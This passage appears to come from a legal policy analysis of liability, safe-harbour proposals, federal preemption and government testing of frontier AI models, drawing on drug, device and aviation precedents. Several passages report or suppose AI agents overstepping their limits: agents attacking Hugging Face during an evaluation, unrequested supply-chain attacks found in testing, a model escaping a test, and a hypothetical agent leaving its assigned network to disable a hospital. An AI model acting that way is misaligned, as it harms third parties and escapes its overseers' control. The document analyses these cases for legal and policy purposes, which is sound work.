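Another version of the bill, listed in its history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), was less generous to developers. If a model held a valid certificate when the claimant was injured, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, though the claimant could have rebutted this with evidence. The presumption might have changed little in a negligence suit, because a claimant already has to prove that the defendant was careless. But a jury might have given more weight to an official presumption than to an ordinary certificate.

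Neither protection is in the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This resembles the *Restatement*'s treatment of regulatory compliance, though the California clause concerns an audit and does not require the developer to have done well in it.

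A developer can therefore tell a jury about a good audit, which it might not be able to do in a strict liability trial in Pennsylvania. An injured person can also cite a bad audit, for example if an auditor warned that nobody was checking an agent's internet access and the agent later used that access to attack a hospital. But the law does not make a developer liable solely for failing to meet one of the standards, and audits are voluntary.

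The value of a good audit would also depend on what the auditor examined. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a firm had a sound procedure for reporting incidents without testing whether its model could help a terrorist.

The state will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". A developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This prevents direct payment for a favourable report, but not the subtler conflict of interest that Europe's notified bodies face.

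The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the state agency has until the start of 2028 to develop the requirements for designation, so developers may have to wait a year or more for an audit they can cite under the new clause.

### The case for a safe harbour

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, proposed a more carefully limited shield than the one in Illinois. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that a government commission should license several private standard-setting bodies. Developers could voluntarily join one and follow its safety and security standards, and the body would audit them about once a year. Certified developers would be immune from tort suits over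 their customers' misuse of the models.

A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could therefore have been sued over the attack on Hugging Face even with a certificate, because its agents carried out the attack during an internal evaluation.

Ball compares AI developers with telephone and electricity companies. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, but people harmed by a fire may be able to sue an electricity company if its badly maintained line started it. At a conference in December, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, made a similar comparison with computer manufacturers, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026).

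The comparison with a phone company is persuasive for ordinary misuse, such as a salesman asking a model to write a misleading email, but weaker when a model gives a user a dangerous ability he lacked. Safeguards also give developers more control over misuse than a phone company has over its customers' calls. If victims could sue over careless safeguards, developers would have another reason to improve them. The person who misused the model may also be unable to pay, which would leave his victims with no one else to collect damages from.

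The proposal also gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny without the government forcing them. Ball expects private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. He worries that a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying from industries and professions that want to slow competition from AI.

But private bodies would compete for developers' business, as notified bodies do, and a developer might choose the least demanding one that could provide legal protection. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Officials might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially if it exposed several large companies to lawsuits because of a mistake involving one of them.

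*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes a related bargain in which responsible developers would face less liability in exchange for greater openness. Its premise is that secrecy in AI development benefits no one. But lawsuits can force firms to disclose what they knew, so a legislature that gave up lawsuits would need to be sure it got better information in return. The paper accepts that tort law cannot prevent every harm and calls for regulation as well.

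The proposals differ greatly in how they would treat the same incident. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to disable hospital equipment, seriously injuring 120 people whose losses total $300 million. A court finds that the developer was careless about its safeguards, though not grossly so, and would normally make the developer pay for all the losses. The developer has met all the conditions for protection. The last column assumes the same injuries and degree of carelessness, but the model escaped from the developer's own test and no criminal was involved.

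| Rule | Developer pays after criminal misuse | Developer pays after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | $300 million | $300 million |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Early SB 813 with an affirmative defence | Nothing | Nothing, if the certificate covered the model |
| SB 813 as signed | $300 million | $300 million |
| Ball's proposal | Nothing | $300 million |

Ball also suggested that a legislature could limit the safe harbour to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million in property damage. Above that level, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, or the protection could end altogether. This proposal is almost the reverse of SB 3444, which would protect developers only from the largest harms. It fits Shavell's model better, because the threat of a large judgment would still give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes.

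### Whether federal preemption would block lawsuits

Congress could also restrict lawsuits without mentioning them, as it did for medical devices in 1976. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, raises that possibility. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

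That wording does not refer to damages suits. A claim that a developer used careless safeguards should normally survive, because it does not depend on a duty to publish, audit or report. A claim that the developer failed to warn users of a danger is more vulnerable, since a duty to warn is arguably an obligation of risk transparency. In *Riegel* and *Durnell*, the Supreme Court treated duties enforced through lawsuits as state "requirements", and a developer could ask the Court to read "obligations" the same way.

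The injured person could reasonably reply that the duty to warn is much older than AI, so a court that enforces it may not be imposing a "new" obligation. Congress could avoid years of argument by adding a clause saying that the Act does not affect liability under state product liability law. It added a similar clause for over-the-counter drugs in 1997.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would change Section 9(b) to "floor preemption", which lets states keep or adopt laws more protective than the federal one. The clause would then be a much weaker defense against an injured person's claim, because a state duty to give a stronger warning would normally count as more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the revision's exact effect on lawsuits was still uncertain.

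The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard for AI. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, so its concern about conflicting rules is understandable. But an estimate of what those laws cost does not show that Congress should also stop injured people from suing.

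Any federal bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next House, which may make a broad preemption clause harder to pass.

### Laws and bills that preserve liability

Since January 2026, under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

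If an agent broke into a company's network during a test, its developer could not avoid liability just by proving that no employee had told it to. Government testing could then influence the argument about what the developer should have foreseen. For example, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulation. Although AISI had switched off some safeguards, OpenAI would find it difficult to call a similar attack unforeseeable after that finding.

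US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. This would settle whether product liability law applies to AI systems. Courts have not always treated software as a product, and a claimant who cannot use product liability law may have to rely on negligence.

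Breaches by AI agents in the summer of 2026 prompted further proposals. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawmakers and legal experts were considering using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Federal Trade Commission rules and new federal laws to hold developers responsible. Existing law may not make clear whether developers are responsible.

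The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, shows why. Many of its offences require someone to gain access to a computer intentionally or knowingly. This requirement is easy to apply to a human hacker, but harder to apply when an agent breaks into a system that its developer told it to leave alone. The Act lets some victims sue for damages, but expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A developer whose main mistake was to build or isolate its agent carelessly might therefore escape liability under the Act, and the victim would have to rely on state law.

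Under state law, a victim may be able to sue any of several companies. Legal experts told Reuters that these could include the company that created a rogue agent, the company that deployed it, or the company whose systems it breached. If a hospital's supplier failed to fix an old flaw and an AI agent used it to steal patients' records, a court might have to divide the loss between the supplier and the agent's developer.

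### Leniency from regulators and prosecutors

On 12 November 2026, the White House task force on AI discussed a different kind of protection. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, its members considered how to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences.

Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, cited an unnamed official who said that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. The aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described the beneficiaries differently, as companies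 whose defences AI-powered attacks had overwhelmed.

The first account could cover a developer whose agent attacked someone, while the second covers the victim of the attack. The case for leniency is stronger for the victim. A company that had reasonable defences a year ago may not have had time to adapt to much more capable attackers, and regulators need it to report what happened. A developer has more control over whether its own agent attacks anyone.

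On either account, the advice concerns what regulators do. An agency's decision not to fine a company does not stop the company's customers from suing it. If a bank reported that an AI agent had stolen its customers' savings, regulators might take no action against the bank while the customers demanded their money back. The bank's report could help the customers prove their case, unless another law kept it confidential. A company that fears lawsuits more than fines would therefore have little reason to change its behaviour.

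Texas's existing AI law illustrates the same distinction. It gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while following recognised risk management standards. The defence applies when the attorney general enforces the law, which does not itself let private individuals sue. It is not a general defence to an injury claim.

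Federal prosecutors have offered a more limited incentive for testing. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, urged companies to limit what their AI agents can do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing".

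Prosecutors generally consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek. They might therefore be more lenient with a developer that invited testers in and acted on their findings. The announcement promises no immunity, and a decision by prosecutors would not prevent a private suit. Boeing, for example, had to pay a criminal fine and also compensate the families of crash victims.

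The department's task force has other responsibilities that could make enforcement stricter or more lenient. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

### Government testing as a defence in court

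No AI developer appears to have argued in court that a government test should defeat or reduce an injury claim. One reason is that the claims so far have mostly concerned dangers other than the cyberattacks and weapons that CAISI tests for. For example, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites a suit in which Iowa accuses OpenAI of deceiving parents, and a good result on a hacking test would not rebut that accusation.

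Timing is another obstacle. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI argued that Adam had misused the product. The company had released GPT-4o, the model he used, in May 2024, three months before signing its first testing agreement with the US government.

A developer could more naturally raise the defence in a suit over a cyberattack by a newer, tested model. It could argue that it had fixed the flaws that expert evaluators found when they examined the model before release. But if it relied on a favourable finding, the injured person would have a strong reason to demand CAISI's unpublished results.

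## What carries over to frontier AI

Governments have combined testing with liability in very different ways.

| Product | Who tests it | Can the examiner block it? | Effect on injury suits | Who bears the loss | Evidence of better products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with premarket approval | Manufacturer; FDA reviews | Yes | Bars most | Mostly patients and their insurers | Indirect; protected firms may take less care |
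| Devices with 510(k) clearance | Manufacturer; FDA compares with an older device | Yes | Little | Manufacturer, if the patient wins | Unclear; fewer recalls, but less risky devices |
| Prescription drugs | Manufacturer; FDA reviews | Yes | Little for brand-name drugs; bars most suits over generics | Brand-name manufacturer, or the generic patient | Trials show whether new drugs work |
| Pesticides | Manufacturer; EPA reviews | Yes | Bars most suits over missing health warnings | Mostly users | Little direct evidence |
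| Aircraft | Mostly the manufacturer, partly on the FAA's behalf | Yes | Little, until a small plane is 18 years old | Usually the manufacturer | Excellent safety record, but the 737 MAX passed |
| Anti-terrorism products | Seller; DHS reviews | No | Caps or may defeat claims after an attack | Victims, above the cap | None published |
| European breast implants | Manufacturer; private body audits | Yes | Little; patients may also sue the certifier | Manufacturer, certifier or patient | Audits missed a long fraud |
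| Frontier AI models | Developer and government testers | No | None so far | Developer, if the victim wins | Developers fixed specific flaws |

An agency's power to block a product does not determine whether injured people can sue. For example, the FAA can keep an aircraft out of service, but its certificate rarely prevents a lawsuit. DHS cannot stop a firm from selling a scanner, but it can cap the firm's liability.

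### A lawsuit over a disabled hospital

Suppose CAISI, the US testing centre, tests a new model's hacking ability for two weeks. In 4 of 20 simulated attacks, the model also breaks into a computer outside its assigned target. CAISI tells the developer, which adds a filter and releases the model. A software company then builds a security agent on the model and uses it to look for flaws in a client's network. The agent leaves that network, enters a hospital's systems and disables them for three days. A patient dies because her doctors cannot see her records, and her family sues the developer under state law for careless design and inadequate warnings.

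The hospital could sue too, but many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so it might not recover its lost income.

The developer cannot argue express preemption, because Congress has not written a preemption clause for AI models. Even if Congress copied the clause for medical devices, CAISI's test might not help the developer. CAISI does not require a developer to keep the design it tested, so the family's claim would not add to any federal requirement. In that respect, the test is closer to the clearance in *Lohr* than to the approval in *Riegel*.

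The developer could instead argue implied preemption. It could not claim, as generic drug manufacturers can, that federal law prevented it from obeying state law, because no federal rule stopped it from adding stronger safeguards. It would have to argue that the government examined the danger and chose not to act, and that a jury should not overrule that choice.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) (reproduced by FindLaw). Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat in 1995, and the propeller of its outboard motor struck and killed her. Her husband sued the manufacturer for selling the motor without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard could have required guards, but it decided not to in 1990, after an advisory group had studied them for 18 months. The group found that a guard might prevent cuts but cause more blunt injuries, because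 it makes the motor larger under water. Fitting guards to every existing boat would also have been very expensive.

The Illinois Supreme Court treated the Coast Guard's decision not to require guards as a federal policy against requiring them. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the Coast Guard had concluded only that the data did not justify a national rule. A jury could still find that this motor needed a guard. Federal law would preempt a claim that conflicted with a Coast Guard regulation, but the Coast Guard had issued none on the subject.

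The family's case is easier than Sprietsma's in one respect. The Coast Guard could have required propeller guards and decided not to, but CAISI cannot require anything, so its failure to object is weaker evidence of a federal policy.

The developer could reply that the boating statute expressly preserved common-law liability and that no similar clause covers AI testing. A Federalist Society commentary, also called *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, warned that the ruling might not decide cases under other statutes. According to Go Syfert's *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), an index of later citations, the trial court in *Sikkelee* declined to follow the ruling in 2017 because the Coast Guard does not have to certify every boat. An appeals court reversed that decision the next year, and in any case no federal agency certifies AI models either.

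*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) would be more useful to the developer. The Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without an airbag because the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. President Trump also deliberately chose voluntary testing. But his order covers access to models for testing, not which safeguards a developer may choose, and it is not a safety regulation like the one in *Geier*.

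Anthropic might have a slightly better argument in a suit over Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on the model after Anthropic made specific commitments and CAISI tested the new safeguards. If a commitment required a particular filter, a claim that Anthropic should have used a different one could conflict with that commitment. Still, lifting export controls does not establish that a model is safe to use in hospitals.

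A developer can use a compliance defence only if there is a rule it complied with. CAISI has no pass mark. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In most states, the developer could still show the jury that it had cooperated and added a filter.

The government contractor defence fits badly because the government did not buy the model or approve precise specifications for it. Telling CAISI about known dangers would meet only one of the three conditions in *Boyle*. The defence would be more plausible if the military had ordered a version built to its own specifications and that version had disabled the hospital.

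The SAFETY Act would protect the developer only if it had obtained a separate award from DHS and the incident counted as an act of terrorism. An incident in which an agent strayed from a routine security check would probably not count, though a terrorist's deliberate use of the same agent might.

The developer might also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), some legal scholars think the law does not cover tools like ChatGPT, because these tools create content themselves. Breaking into a hospital's network resembles publishing other people's content even less than creating content does.

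The developer could argue that the software company had removed a safeguard, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Arguments like these would be its best, and they have little to do with preemption or immunity.

### How the test report could help the family

The developer would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable, because CAISI had warned it in a report before release that the model sometimes attacked computers outside its target. In many states, evidence that a firm knowingly disregarded a serious danger can also support punitive damages.

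The developer would answer that it had acted on the warning by adding a filter. The family would then ask whether anyone had tested the filter. If CAISI had offered to repeat the test and the developer had released the model without waiting, the jury might not give the developer much credit for the filter.

First, the family has to obtain the report. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A court can order the developer to hand over its copy, but the government may object if the report contains classified information. The June order makes such an objection more likely because it provides for a classified hacking test.

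A favourable report would help the developer less than an unfavourable one would hurt it. If the model attacked an outside computer in 1% of runs, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no attack in 20 test runs. But refusing the test might not be safer for the developer, because the family could argue that a careful firm would have accepted it.

### Whether frontier AI suits an approval system

Congress could create a stronger review, which would give developers a better argument for protection from liability. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) considered whether FDA-style approval could work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, which lets the regulator stop the firm from proceeding based on the test data.

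The regulator's veto encourages firms to test more than they otherwise would. It also gives a drug company a reason to behave well after one approval, because the company will need permission for its next product. AI developers release new models often, so a veto could influence them in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

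| Condition | How drugs meet it | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The regulator reviews a particular molecule | Further training, or new software around a model, can change its risks |
| Identifiable firms | High costs and patents make developers easy to find | The main developers are known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests that measure risk | Scientists know how to look for dangers such as liver damage | There are no established indicators of catastrophic risk |
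| Testing that the regulator can observe | Firms register drugs under study, and hospitals take part in trials | Developers can test in private and may not document the results |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers expect approved products | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power, but smaller or foreign projects may escape notice |

Carpenter and Ezell think that enforcement and the lack of risk indicators are the biggest obstacles. Testers have become much better at measuring hacking ability since 2024, but hacking is only one of the risks.

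Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

The paper does not rule out approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. A voluntary testing system could similarly teach officials what a compulsory one should measure, but a catastrophe could happen before they have learned enough.

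The AI Now Institute draws a more favourable lesson from drug regulation, though it takes no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency. The FDA has the most influence before a product goes on sale, because the company cannot earn money from it until the agency approves it. The FDA has also made companies produce knowledge about how drugs work that they might not otherwise have produced. The institute believes documentation alone would be a big improvement for AI and would give enforcement agencies something to examine after an accident.

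AI Now Institute also argues that FDA-style review suits a particular application better than the general-purpose model it is built on, because nobody can list all of a general model's uses in advance. In the hospital case, someone examining the finished security agent would have known its task and which networks it could reach. CAISI had only the model and could not have known what the software company would build with it.

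The institute adds that the FDA examines both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. AI policy has focused on risks, which makes it hard to judge whether a model's benefits justify them. A hacking test has the same limitation. It can show that a model finds software flaws, but not whether hospitals will fix those flaws before criminals exploit them.

Critics think an approval system for AI would cause more deaths than it prevented. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering requiring developers to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded with the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay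 cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Few people notice deaths caused by such delays, while an agency gets blamed for approving a dangerous drug.

That is a real problem with approval, and a delayed AI model could also hold up work in many industries at once. But the essay is misleading when it compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months many AI models remain in use. Most of a drug's development time goes to research and trials, not the FDA's final decision. A 30-day review would take up roughly 7% to 10% of those 10 to 15 months, while a one-year review could make some models obsolete before release.

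Out of Control also argues that large companies can handle delay and paperwork more easily than start-ups, and that requiring permission to release a tool that generates speech may violate the First Amendment. Both objections apply more strongly to compulsory approval than to lawsuits. A start-up that harms nobody may never face an injury suit, and a claim for damages after a death does not block a model's initial release.

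### Products that change after review

A drug's chemical formula stays the same after approval, but a developer may update a model several times, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The software company in the hospital case may therefore have used a version that CAISI never tested.

The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that use AI. According to Sharkey, it at first accepted only "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. In 2023 it proposed letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will make them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

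For example, a firm whose software detects eye disease might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera, as long as it still detects at least 90% of cases. Adding a different disease would require another review. Similarly, an AI developer could agree with CAISI to repeat only certain tests for routine updates, and that adding live internet access or weakening a filter would require a new evaluation.

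Frequent changes weaken the argument for protecting developers of tested models from liability, because a test of one version is poor evidence about the next. A plan for future changes would help only with those that the developer controls and predicts. Sharkey argues that the FDA's lighter review of adaptive devices should leave ample room for lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which currently get no comparable review.

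### Missing standards

An aircraft certificate shows that a design meets published rules, while a completed CAISI test shows only that the test took place. The older examples of immunity are a poor guide because there is no standard to meet, so a legislature that protected every tested model from liability would protect some that had done badly.

Setting a pass mark would help, but it could create false confidence. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that financial regulators use. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis but did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Similarly, AI testers can examine only the dangers they think of.

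The lack of standards is also a problem for courts. A jury in the hospital case would have no accepted practice to refer to when deciding how much testing was reasonable. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, that much uncertainty leads firms to take too little care, which is a reason to use published standards alongside lawsuits.

### Dependence on the developer

The Boeing case is a weaker warning for AI than it first appears, because CAISI and AISI can run a model themselves, while the FAA relied on Boeing to explain its flight-control software.

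But testers depend on the developer for information about training, internal tests and later changes. There are also few testers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. It also reports that in their documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the developers credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

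Developers could pay for more testers, but the testers might then depend on the companies they test. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that industry fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to firms on how it uses them, which may give the firms leverage over it. AI testers also need a lot of computing power, which they may have to rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which sell AI products.

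Political pressure could also affect the results. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre, which had no permanent leader, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. A testing agency that depends on developers for information and on politicians for its budget needs an outside check, which lawsuits can provide.

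### Harm to third parties

The AI Now Institute stresses that the people who use an AI system are often not the people it affects. A patient who takes a drug accepts its risks in the hope of getting better, usually on a doctor's advice, but the woman who died in the hospital had no say in the software company's choice of model. The institute also notes that doctors and insurers can refuse a bad drug even after the FDA has approved it, whereas few comparable professionals stand between an AI system and the public.

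With AI, the benefits may go mainly to the developer's customers and the harm to other people. This strengthens the case for liability, because strangers, unlike customers, cannot demand a safer model or a lower price before they are hurt. It also weakens one of the arguments for preemption in *Riegel*, that juries see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. That argument is more persuasive when an agency has weighed risks and benefits for the same group of patients.

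The cases about drug and pesticide labels are less relevant here because a bystander never sees the warning. A warning to the software company, for example to block the agent's access to outside networks, might still have prevented the death.

### Losses larger than the developer can pay

A court could probably make a large developer pay for one patient's death, but an attack on hundreds of hospitals might do more damage than the developer could pay for. Suppose a $30 million precaution would halve a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss. It would prevent $50 million in expected harm. But a developer with $20 billion in assets could lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $10 million, and it would have a financial reason to skip it.

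Insurance could reduce the gap. Sharkey notes that insurers collect information from many policyholders and can advise them how to reduce risk. The maker of an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease already carries malpractice insurance and covers doctors who use the system. If the law required developers to carry insurance, more money would be available for victims, and insurers would have a reason to examine safeguards before setting a price. But insurers might be unwilling to cover a $100 billion loss.

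Suing the examiner would not fill the gap either. French patients could pursue TÜV after PIP went bankrupt, but the immunity in *Varig* would probably protect CAISI. For the largest losses, lawsuits are not enough without an examiner who can require the $30 million precaution or block the release. A cap on liability would make the problem worse, because a developer that could lose at most $1 billion would save only $500,000 in expected liability by taking the same precaution.
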